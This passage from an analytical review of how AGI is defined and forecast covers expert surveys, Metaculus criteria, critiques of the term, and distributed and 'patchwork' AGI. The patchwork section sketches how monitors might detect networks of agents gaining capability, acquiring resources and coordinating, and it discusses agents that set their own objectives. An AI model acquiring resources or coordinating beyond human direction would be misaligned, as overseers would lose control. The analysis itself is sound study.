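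*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also warns that past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. The latest wait of 18 years fits that habit, but the habit doesn't explain the 45 years forecast in the 2016 round, or why the wait has since shrunk by more than half.

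### Two questions inside one forecast

A threshold also separates when AI will be able to do something from what will follow. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. A capability first appears, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then put it into products and working routines, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

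Two people can give the same forecast for different reasons. Suppose a newspaper asks Maya and Tom how likely it is that a fifth of today's office jobs will have disappeared by 2040. Both answer 22%, so they seem to agree. The newspaper then asks each of them how likely AGI is by 2035, and how likely the job losses are with and without it.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2035 | 80% | 20% |
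| Chance of the job losses if AGI arrives by then | 25% | 70% |
| Chance of the job losses if it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of the job losses** | **22%** | **22%** |

The overall chance is the sum of the chances of the two ways the jobs could go. For Maya it is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.22. For Tom it is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.22.

Maya expects AGI soon but thinks most offices will keep their staff. Tom doubts that AGI will arrive by 2035 but thinks heavy job losses would follow if it did. If AGI arrives in 2033 and nothing else changes their minds, Maya's forecast rises to 25% and Tom's to 70%. A labour minister who had heard only the original 22% could not have foreseen that difference. The minister would also need different evidence for each part of the forecast. Test results help show whether AGI is near, but they are weak evidence about whether employers will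 dismiss people.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried this kind of questioning in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, estimated the social effects of several hypothetical AI results. METR mainly wanted to find where experts disagree most, which even a small group can help with, though eighteen people are too few to settle what will happen. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, because a 20% probability on its own does not help an official judge whether a policy would change the odds.

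The newspaper's questions work only if Maya and Tom mean the same thing by AGI. Suppose Maya would apply the word to a system that does office work as well as the median employee, while Tom would wait until it outdid leading professionals. Suppose also that there are 100 ways the future might go. In 20 of them, AI passes Tom's threshold, and therefore Maya's too, and the job losses happen in 14 of those. In another 60, it passes only Maya's, and the job losses happen in 6. In the remaining 20, it passes neither, and the job losses happen in 2.

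Maya counts 80 futures with AGI, and the jobs disappear in 20 of them, or 25%. Tom counts 20 futures with AGI, and the jobs disappear in 14 of them, or 70%. Without AGI, both get 10%. Every figure in the table stays the same, but Maya and Tom now disagree only about what "AGI" means. With a shared threshold, they would have seen this immediately.

Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI dates. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

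### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date. In the round published in September 2026, it was 2098, 56 years after that round's HLMI date.

The question asks only whether machines *could be built*, so the gap should not include the time society will need to adopt them. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless read it as adoption time when they say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and the second event should come at about the same time as the first, not two generations later. According to Portfolio,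 the surveyors do not know why the gap is so large, though they think that the different definitions and phrasing may contribute. Perhaps "task" makes people think of translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon does in a year.

Even specialists mix up the definitions. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI correctly in the summary of their RAND review, but their chapter on surveys describes it as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That phrase comes from a different survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and describes a much lower threshold. Language models drafted most of the review and people checked it, which may explain the error.

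Changes in the answers to one question are therefore much better evidence than differences between the answers to two. Like the date for HLMI, the date for full automation has moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098. The size of any single move is less certain than the direction, because Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the *same* definition can shift the date by 10 to 15 years, more than the latest five-year change in the date for HLMI.

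### Five dates for AGI and its relatives

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and receive scores for accuracy, has to decide eventually whether each predicted event has happened. It therefore replaces "AGI" with a set of tests. Its question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a former competition for conversational programs;
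- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

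The system must also be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs in one package would not count.

A second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car. It must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

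In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. They had to predict whether most panelists will agree that such AI exists, rather than whether it will pass a test. The institute published the answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

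| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | Four tests, none physical | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI system (July 2026) | Four tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI (December 2024) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| FRI, expert panel (April–May 2026) | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
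| AI Impacts, full automation (December 2024) | Machines could be built for every occupation | 2098 |

Anyone who quotes one of these dates as "the date experts expect AGI" is choosing among very different events. A system could pass all four tests for weakly general AI without being able to do any job. Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable tests probably makes Metaculus's dates earlier, because it narrows what is being forecast. They also report that the community's AGI forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That shift, like the trend in the AI Impacts surveys, is more informative than the date itself, as long as both figures come from the same question.

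FRI's even-odds date of 2050 applies only if the panel recognises AGI before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who holds both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional even-odds date would be somewhat later. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047, with the same condition.

FRI's own reporting shows how easily a forecast of expert agreement can be mistaken for a forecast of AI progress. In late 2025 it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what *share of the panel* would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" is not giving rapid progress a 23% chance. FRI corrected its wording after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the difference, according to an update on the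 forum page for *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids the problem by asking for the chance that *most* panelists will agree, so the answer is a probability, though of agreement among experts.

Differences in definition cannot explain every gap in the table. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while FRI's definition requires neither. HLMI is the harder target in both respects, yet its date is eight years earlier. FRI's comparison with the best tenth of each profession may explain part of this, but the two surveys also asked different people in different ways, so adjusting the definition alone would not convert one date into the other.

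### A destination that is clear from afar

Outside forecasting, people can use a vague term for a long time to indicate roughly where AI is heading. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in the first post of her Substack that a writer in 2016 took 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In a debate like that, it mattered little whether "advanced" meant matching the median worker or the best one.

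In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a vague destination, one that is clear from afar but disputed on arrival. A family setting out from Scotland to London does not need to agree on where London begins. In the outer suburbs, though, one passenger may use a map to argue that they have arrived, while another uses the same map to argue that they have an hour to go.

Toner makes a similar argument in a 2026 post that calls the term almost useless. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. One person may use "AGI" for a chatbot with tools, another for AI that could run civilisation unaided, and a third for a conscious machine that works like the brain. While all AI was narrow, any of these ideas was enough to distinguish AGI from existing systems. If AI had then improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because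 its abilities are so uneven, the best systems now satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

The arguments of early 2026 support her view. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and asked for clearer milestones. A few weeks later Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, applied a hiring test to the next Claude model. He argued that AI meets the definition only when an employer would prefer it to a person for almost any job, which was clearly not yet true.

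Stating a definition of AGI helps, but people can still disagree about whether a system meets it. In October 2026 the website Cybernews gave 103 researchers the same description of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already existed, while 3.9% said nobody could ever build one. The sample is small, but the answers vary widely. The terms "a wide range" and "well-trained" leave about as much room for disagreement as "AGI" itself.

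Toner would replace the term "AGI" with whatever the speaker means by it. She thinks someone who expects a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Someone who only means that AI has a long way to go can say so. For people who expect a radically transformed world, she suggests citing vivid signs of it, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

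This is good advice for a conversation, and it would have helped Maya and Tom. It helps less in a survey, because "fully automated" needs as much defining as AGI does. The survey would have to specify how many decisions people could still make in research that counts as fully automated. But the AI Impacts series supports Toner in one respect, since its main question has worked for a decade without the word AGI. A threshold is useful for forecasting because it fixes a condition, and forecasters could keep that condition without using the word.

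Toner makes an exception for "superintelligence", which she considers vague but still far enough away to indicate a direction. But by October, 5.9% of the Cybernews respondents thought superintelligence already existed, and in November Elon Musk said it had arrived.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding aim, not just to replace the term. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and they argue that talk of AGI makes these traps worse. One trap is treating a definition as if it could be free of values, and they give the Legg-Hutter formula for universal intelligence as an example.

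Another trap is the "illusion of consensus", in which people share a word and assume that they share a goal. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants rehearsed government responses to AGI, and their recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined it and how much time they thought they had. In Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*, a co-author of the traps paper urges policymakers to be doubly suspicious when industry proposes policies that assume AGI is in the public interest. An official can act on that warning by asking which definition a company is using. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's 2023 "levels" paper avoids this trap because it calls for open discussion of the disagreements. A threshold can therefore help people avoid the trap if it is clearly defined.

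They also argue that the pursuit of AGI is "supercharging bad science", because almost any result can look like progress towards a vague goal. One of their examples is a research team that took a model's ability to link objects to their visual context as evidence of "imagination". They also object when researchers find something interesting while exploring their data and then present it as though they had set out to test it. Fixing a threshold in advance would help with this second problem, because a laboratory that had committed to matching the median adult on ten abilities could not later claim that its target was eight. It would not help with the "imagination" example, because a badly chosen test measures the wrong thing however precise the score is.

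In a "goal lottery", money, fashion or luck decides what a field pursues. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, for decades while the industry bet on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. If everyone now pursues AGI, an equally good idea may be going unfunded. This is a serious objection to making AGI the field's only aim, but not to forecasting when it will arrive, just as meteorologists forecast hurricanes without hoping for them. The comparison is imperfect because a forecast of early AGI may attract investors and so speed up its development, while forecasting a hurricane has no effect on the storm.

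"Generality debt" builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about it. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of inputs and the ability to handle unfamiliar data. If a hospital buys a "general" assistant without deciding whether it will draft letters or suggest diagnoses, the hospital has not established whether the assistant is safe for either use. A threshold with a published task list defines "general" for the test, but the hospital still has to decide how it will use the assistant.

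The remaining trap is "normalized exclusion", and the proposed remedy is to bring more disciplines and communities into setting goals. People who want to keep the threshold can easily accept this. Sarma and colleagues, who find AGI forecasts useful, also want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to take part, because a narrow set of disciplines now dominates the work.

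Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals to a single one. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This improves on AGI in that few people would oppose it. But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this goal seems to create the same illusion of consensus.

### Mueller and AI Now on the fears and the promises

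Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". He made his case in a 2024 paper, which the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises. The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the paper the following year as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), with a subtitle that calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Mueller attributes the fear that AGI could wipe out humanity to three fallacies.

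Mueller first rejects the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's. This is an objection to treating intelligence as a single substance that a machine might acquire in human quantities. It has less force against a threshold such as HLMI, which concerns what machines can do and doesn't assume such a substance. If Mueller is right that no machine will ever have the full range of human abilities, he can answer "never" to the survey question.

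His second criticism is of anthropomorphism, which means crediting machines with human goals, desires and a wish to survive. Most capability thresholds don't assume any of these. The 2023 "levels" paper, for example, rates autonomy separately from capability. Passing an AGI threshold would not show whether an AI system behaves as if it had goals of its own, so that has to be tested directly.

Mueller also disputes the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. In terms of the newspaper's questions, he is challenging the step from AGI to its consequences, so he could accept the earliest date in the table and still think catastrophe very unlikely. A threshold helps him here because, without a separate date for the capability, his position would be hard to distinguish from that of someone who expects AI to improve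 slowly.

*The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and undefined that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change and AI is more likely to succeed. If AGI is always about to arrive, companies always have a reason to ask for more money and computing power, and governments have an excuse to ignore what current systems are doing to people. The institute thinks warnings of human extinction have much the same effect, because they also portray flawed products as all-powerful.

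It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The United States spent a billion dollars on that programme hoping for general advances in AI, and it failed even by its own standards. The comparison is a fair warning about large promises, but one failure from the 1980s is weak evidence about companies whose systems now prove theorems.

The charge is strongest when nobody has defined the term. A company that promises "AGI soon" can keep promising it indefinitely, or declare success whenever that suits its investors. If it promised a specific score on a test that somebody else runs, it could fail in public. But the industry's critics also benefit from asking about AGI. AI Now cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers to show that the industry's confidence is not widely shared: 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That result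 works as a rebuttal only because respondents and readers have some idea of what AGI is.

AI Now objects that talk of AGI makes engineers authorities on medicine, schools and work, and reduces the people who do those jobs to bystanders. It argues that nurses, for example, should have a say in how AI is introduced into patient care. A better definition of AGI would not answer this objection, because a hospital with a system that had passed even a very precise AGI test would still need to ask its nurses which parts of their work to hand over.

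## Definitions that look at groups of agents and at people working with AI

The tests described so far assess one AI at a time. Suppose there are three AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. One searches the web well but can't do arithmetic, a second does arithmetic but reads poorly, and a third reads well but has no access to the web. Each would fail an AGI test by a wide margin, but if they can pass work to each other, they may together manage tasks that none of them could do alone. A system-level definition applies to the group as a whole. People who favour such definitions think general intelligence may first appear in such groups, where tests of single models would miss it.

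### How a cockpit remembers

The idea that a group can have mental abilities its members lack comes partly from studies of people at work. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins analysed how airline crews keep track of speeds before landing. As an airliner slows down, it has to extend wing panels called slats and flaps, because the wing shape that works at high speed won't hold the plane up at low speed. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight, and forgetting that speed can cause a fatal accident.

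Hutchins, a qualified pilot who had observed crews on more than 100 flights, described the procedure on one type of jet. About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from an instrument and opens a booklet at the card for that weight. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with only the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The crew slide markers called "speed bugs" to these numbers on the rims of both airspeed dials. Later, when they are much busier, they don't have to recall the numbers because they can see the needle approaching a marker and change the wing setting.

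In Hutchins's view, the whole cockpit does the remembering, including the card, the markers and two people who check each other's dials. He thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, because they reduce what the pilots need to remember without improving the pilots' own memories. Even a perfect theory of individual memory therefore wouldn't explain how the crew gets the speeds right. This approach is called *distributed cognition*. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh later stated its general principle, that things belong to the same cognitive process because of how they work together, wherever they are.

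Testing only the pilots' memories would underestimate what the cockpit as a whole can remember. However, the cockpit's memory handles one narrow job, and regulations and airline policy prescribe nearly every step. Distributed cognition gives a good reason to consider judging a larger unit than the individual, but no reason to expect that unit to be general.

### Collective superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. It could do what people do but much faster, think better, or be collective. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

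Bostrom thought groups do best on problems that they can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately. Designing an aircraft fits this description better than writing a great poem. A group can improve by adding members, adding more capable ones, or organising its existing members better. So a collective superintelligence could in principle emerge without any single member becoming much cleverer.

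This definition compares a collective superintelligence with "current" cognitive systems, which in Bostrom's sense already include large companies and scientific communities, so it has to outperform those too. He noted that present-day humanity might come close to qualifying if measured against people in the Pleistocene. Genewein and colleagues use a fixed baseline for a similar reason when they compare ASI with large organisations limited to 2010 technology.

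### Services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "Comprehensive AI Services" in place of the usual picture of superintelligence as a single agent that rewrites itself. A service is a bounded job that an AI system does for somebody, such as translating a document. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, which include AI research and development. Better AI then makes the next round of research faster, and this can continue without any individual system modifying itself.

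One product of this research is a service that develops new services. Suppose a museum wants software that reads faded Georgian church registers, and none exists. The development service would interpret the request, ask the museum some questions, suggest a design, build and test the software, and monitor how well it works. The resulting software would be narrow, and it wouldn't need to contain the system that built it. The generality lies in the ability to supply whatever narrow service is missing. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI, for "general".

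Some services would coordinate others, so a customer might not notice how many were involved. Agents would be only one kind of product. Drexler expected people to keep choosing the goals and fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight for some time.

The opening assumption seems to imply that a collection of services could become general without an AGI agent at its centre, but not that this will happen before somebody builds a single general AI. Large language models have since made that order less obvious, because one trained network can translate, write software and answer legal questions. Drexler's scheme allows for broad services as well as narrow ones, so language models don't refute it. But if most of the services come from one model, testing that model will reveal much of what the whole collection can do.

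### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest recent version of the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as AI that can perform any task people can routinely perform, and argue that it may first exist as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are not AGI individually but have complementary skills. They claim only that this is plausible enough for safety researchers to prepare for it.

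Agents can have complementary skills even if they all run on the same model. One may be able to use a search engine, another to run code, and a third may have a harness with rules about tax law. A specialised harness usually helps in its own area and can make an agent worse elsewhere, so agents that start out alike become specialists.

The most capable model is also too expensive for most jobs, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market with many specialised agents and software that directs work among them.

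*Delegation* lets a network of agents combine these separate skills. An agent that receives a task can pass it to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it. If no single agent can do the whole task, the agents can split it up, restate it or work on it together. Delegation also lets the network work around the limits of a single model, such as how much text it can process at once.

An *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns the work and assembles the results, often manages the process. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a better orchestrator could suddenly make a whole network much more capable, even if every other agent stayed the same. They also think a patchwork could work without an orchestrator if agents could find each other and borrow or buy the skills they needed.

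For this to work, the agents need *communication protocols*, shared rules for exchanging requests and results. Tomašev and colleagues mention the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI systems to data sources, and Google Cloud's Agent2Agent protocol. Such protocols let an agent find out what another can do and send it work in a form it can use. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

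#### Four agents write a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the process with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for company filings and market news. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the important figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using those figures and the market news. Agent A then turns everything into a coherent summary.

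Suppose B finds two years of accounts and a news story about a factory fire. C finds that revenue rose from $400 million to $460 million while net income fell from $40 million to $23 million. D calculates that revenue grew by 15% and that profit fell from 10% of revenue to 5%. A can then report that sales are growing but the profit margin has halved, and that the fire may be one reason. If C had taken the revenue from the wrong column, A's conclusion could have been badly wrong even though D's arithmetic was correct, so the group also needs a way to check what its members pass on.

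Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. But that depends on which tools each member has. D fails on its own partly because it has no search tool. If it had one and could read the filings, it might write the entire report, and the joint ability would become the ability of a single agent, even though the group's report would be the same. The example would be more convincing if D still failed with every tool the others had, because then the group would be making up for a lack of skill and not just a lack of access.

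#### What slows the patchwork down

Tomašev and colleagues expect the timing of a patchwork AGI to depend on both technical progress and *transaction costs*, which are everything a business has to spend to put agents to work and connect them to each other. For instance, a company may need to reorganise its records and decide who checks the agents' work. While these costs stay high, few agents exchange work, and the network can do little more than its members can individually.

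When firms adopted electricity and computers, they spent heavily on reorganisation at first, and measured productivity fell before it rose. Economists call this pattern the "productivity J-curve", and it may recur with agents. But if common standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network of agents could grow much faster than the safety measures around it.

#### How anyone would know it had arrived

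A single AGI could at least sit an exam. A patchwork might never have a clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a "collective capability signature". The agents must routinely solve tasks that none of them can solve alone, and they must do so in enough areas of thought to count as general. Monitors would also track:

- the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete;
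- how often new combinations of agents produce a new kind of ability;
- whether some agents settle into stable clusters that exchange a lot of information, which might become lasting "intelligence cores".

A sudden improvement in problem-solving would be especially worrying if the agents were also acquiring resources and coordinating more closely. The improvement might also be gradual, in which case the trend would be more informative than any threshold.

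The main criterion has a gap, because a network can meet it even when most of its gain over its best agent comes from sending tasks to the right specialist. Suppose a network attempts 100 tasks from ten areas of work. Its best agent solves 55 of them. When each task goes to the agent best suited to it, the total rises to 80. When the agents also divide tasks and combine their results, it rises to 92. No agent could solve the last 12 tasks alone, which is what the signature requires. But the larger gain, from 55 to 80, consists of 25 tasks that individual specialists can each solve unaided.

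A network with a perfect specialist for every human task would therefore be completely general yet never show the signature. This is odd because directing each task to the best agent is central to the patchwork idea. A better criterion would be whether the network passes a test of general ability that each of its members fails.

### Intelligence as something social

Tomašev and colleagues see a group of agents as one place where general intelligence might appear. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social, and that the idea of a single machine mind overtaking humanity is "almost certainly wrong". They doubt that "human scale" means much, because what people can do already depends on other people.

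Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their social groups. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over periods longer than a working life. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent, in function, than the scribe. They think AI continues this sequence because language models learn from the accumulated record of people communicating.

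They and other colleagues also found social patterns inside individual models. The written reasoning of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, resembled a debate in which different points of view question and correct each other. The researchers tested the effect by amplifying this conversation, and concluded that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, and other models developed the same behavior when they were rewarded only for correct answers.

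This is evidence that debate improves reasoning, but it doesn't favour groups as clearly as Evans and colleagues suggest, because all of the debate took place within one model. If a single model can reproduce the benefits of a discussion, there may be less reason to assemble a group, and a test of that model would already reflect those benefits.

Evans and colleagues expect most future intelligence to come from "centaurs", mixtures of people and AI. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or large numbers of both may work together in changing combinations. They want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles no matter who fills them, and they want similar role protocols for agents. They compare the usual way of training a model, in which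 people rate its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can work for billions of agents.

In a talk in November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. His examples are corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which all have abilities that people lack on their own. He sees AI as another way of extending human relationships.

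Weyl's example of this is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing from after the Second World War. Factories gave workers information about the rest of the production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. Managers had to choose the most relevant information because nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car. He also stresses *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but this becomes common knowledge only when a child laughs.

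Whether Weyl is right about superintelligence depends on the reference group. A car company is superintelligent compared with one person, because no individual can do everything it does. It isn't superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, which includes existing companies in the baseline. Weyl's real purpose is to change how engineers think. He argues that AI becomes dangerous and less useful when its designers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable. That may be good advice, but his definition isn't useful for forecasting, because human societies met it thousands of years ago.

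### Taking part in institutions as a requirement

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, lists 23 properties that he thinks a general intelligence may need, including "institutional intelligence". He argues that much of humanity's ability to solve problems lies in rules, norms and organisations that outlast their members. He cites Hutchins's work on ship navigation, where people, instruments and procedures together compute the ship's position. In Bakshi's view, an AI that is outside such structures, or is only a tool within them, lacks part of what makes human intelligence general.

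Bakshi's main example is law. A judge learns from earlier decisions and makes a new one that constrains later judges, so the judge both follows the institution and changes it. To explain what such participation requires, he draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules must have eight properties to work as law. They must be general, public, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, they must not apply retroactively, and officials must enforce them as announced. According to Bakshi, an AI must be able to reason about all eight, keep track of them and act on them if it is to be a participant in an institution rather than a tool.

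Bakshi sometimes requires an AI to be *able* to take part in institutions and sometimes requires it to be part of one already. Suppose a country forbids AI systems to argue cases before its tribunals and then repeals the ban. If generality requires actual participation, an AI may become more general on the day the law changes, although it has learned nothing. Morris and colleagues designed their definition to avoid this kind of result. The ability requirement is more plausible, and an examiner could use a mock tribunal to test whether an AI meets it.

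Bakshi admits that this requirement doesn't identify a specific feature that current systems lack, and that researchers haven't settled whether an AI that doesn't meet the requirement would be insufficient or only incomplete. Since humans are the only known example of general intelligence, he may also have mistaken a feature of human life for something general intelligence requires.

He does make a testable prediction that, across models, scores for institutional intelligence should correlate more closely with scores for passing on culture than either does with scores for causal reasoning. He suggests using how well agents coordinate with each other as a proxy for institutional intelligence. This is a weak proxy, because agents can coordinate perfectly in a game with undisputed rules without showing that they can handle disputes over rules, which are largely why courts exist.

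### Does every large firm already qualify?

Definitions that count people as parts of a general intelligence are open to the objection that they include ordinary companies. A large car manufacturer employs engineers, lawyers, accountants and translators, and it can hire anyone else it needs. Together they can do almost any cognitive task that people routinely do. By such a definition, the company was a general intelligence before it had any computers, so calling it "AGI" once its accountants start using a chatbot adds no information.

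Bostrom avoids this objection with his baseline. It also doesn't apply to a patchwork made only of AI agents, which contains no people. Weyl accepts it, since his point is that superintelligence is old. Evans and colleagues can accept most of it, because they describe corporations and states as collective agents and AI as a continuation of the same history. But anyone who wants mixed groups of people and AI to count as AGI, and also wants the term to mark a change, has to answer it.

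A company may not be a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to check. It treats a group as a collective agent when an observer can successfully predict the group's behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The observer doesn't need to look inside the group, and the members don't all have to share the goal.

They illustrate this with a common machine-learning design that has two components, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither component maximises the actual reward, but together they behave like an agent that does.

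A test like this could be too easy to pass, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that considers every outcome equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such trivial cases by requiring the agent's behaviour to change in response to its circumstances. Many companies would probably still pass, since people often predict what a company will do by asking what it is trying to achieve. A school of fish avoiding a predator might also pass, though nobody thinks the school is generally intelligent. Collective agency therefore can't distinguish AGI from an ordinary company, although it may help to establish whether a network of agents has goals of its own.

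Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, but reply that what matters is how much the people do and decide. A group that includes people still counts as patchwork AGI, in what they call a weaker sense, if the AI agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, and the people do only narrow, highly specialised tasks or tasks that require physical action.

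For example, two companies might each launch a water filter. At one, managers choose the product and agents do the market research, design and accounts. At the other, agents choose the product, plan the launch, and hire a chemist to test a sample and a driver to deliver the prototypes. Under the reply, the first company is an ordinary firm with good software, and the second is a patchwork AGI in the weaker sense, provided it can do enough other things. The car manufacturer is also an ordinary firm, so the reply meets the objection as it stands.

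Applying it is harder. Suppose the owner of the agents' company told them to make a profit. The agents chose the filter but not the goal of making a profit, so it is unclear whether they set the objectives. If the owner's instruction disqualifies them, hardly any commercial network could count. If it doesn't, Tomašev and colleagues still don't say how vague an instruction must be before the agents are setting their own objectives. Elsewhere they describe AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people's main role is orchestration and verification. People who orchestrate the agents are coordinating the work, so that economy seems to fail the condition in the reply.

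A narrow task can also make a large contribution. Suppose a network of agents is trying to prove a theorem and asks a mathematician to prove one intermediate step. That step might take only two lines to state but be the one part the agents couldn't solve. An evaluator could check for this by replacing the mathematician with another agent and seeing whether the proof fails. But the evaluator would learn nothing about the agents' thinking by replacing the driver with a delivery robot. The reply is therefore more convincing about physical work than about expert advice.

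The reply also makes AGI depend partly on who is in charge. If the managers of the ordinary company step back and let the same agents choose the next product, the company may become a patchwork AGI without any change in what the agents can do. Morris and colleagues would say that its autonomy had increased but its capability had not. Tomašev and colleagues keep the term from being trivial, but only by combining a claim about what the agents can do with a claim about the power people have given them.

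### What an evaluator would measure

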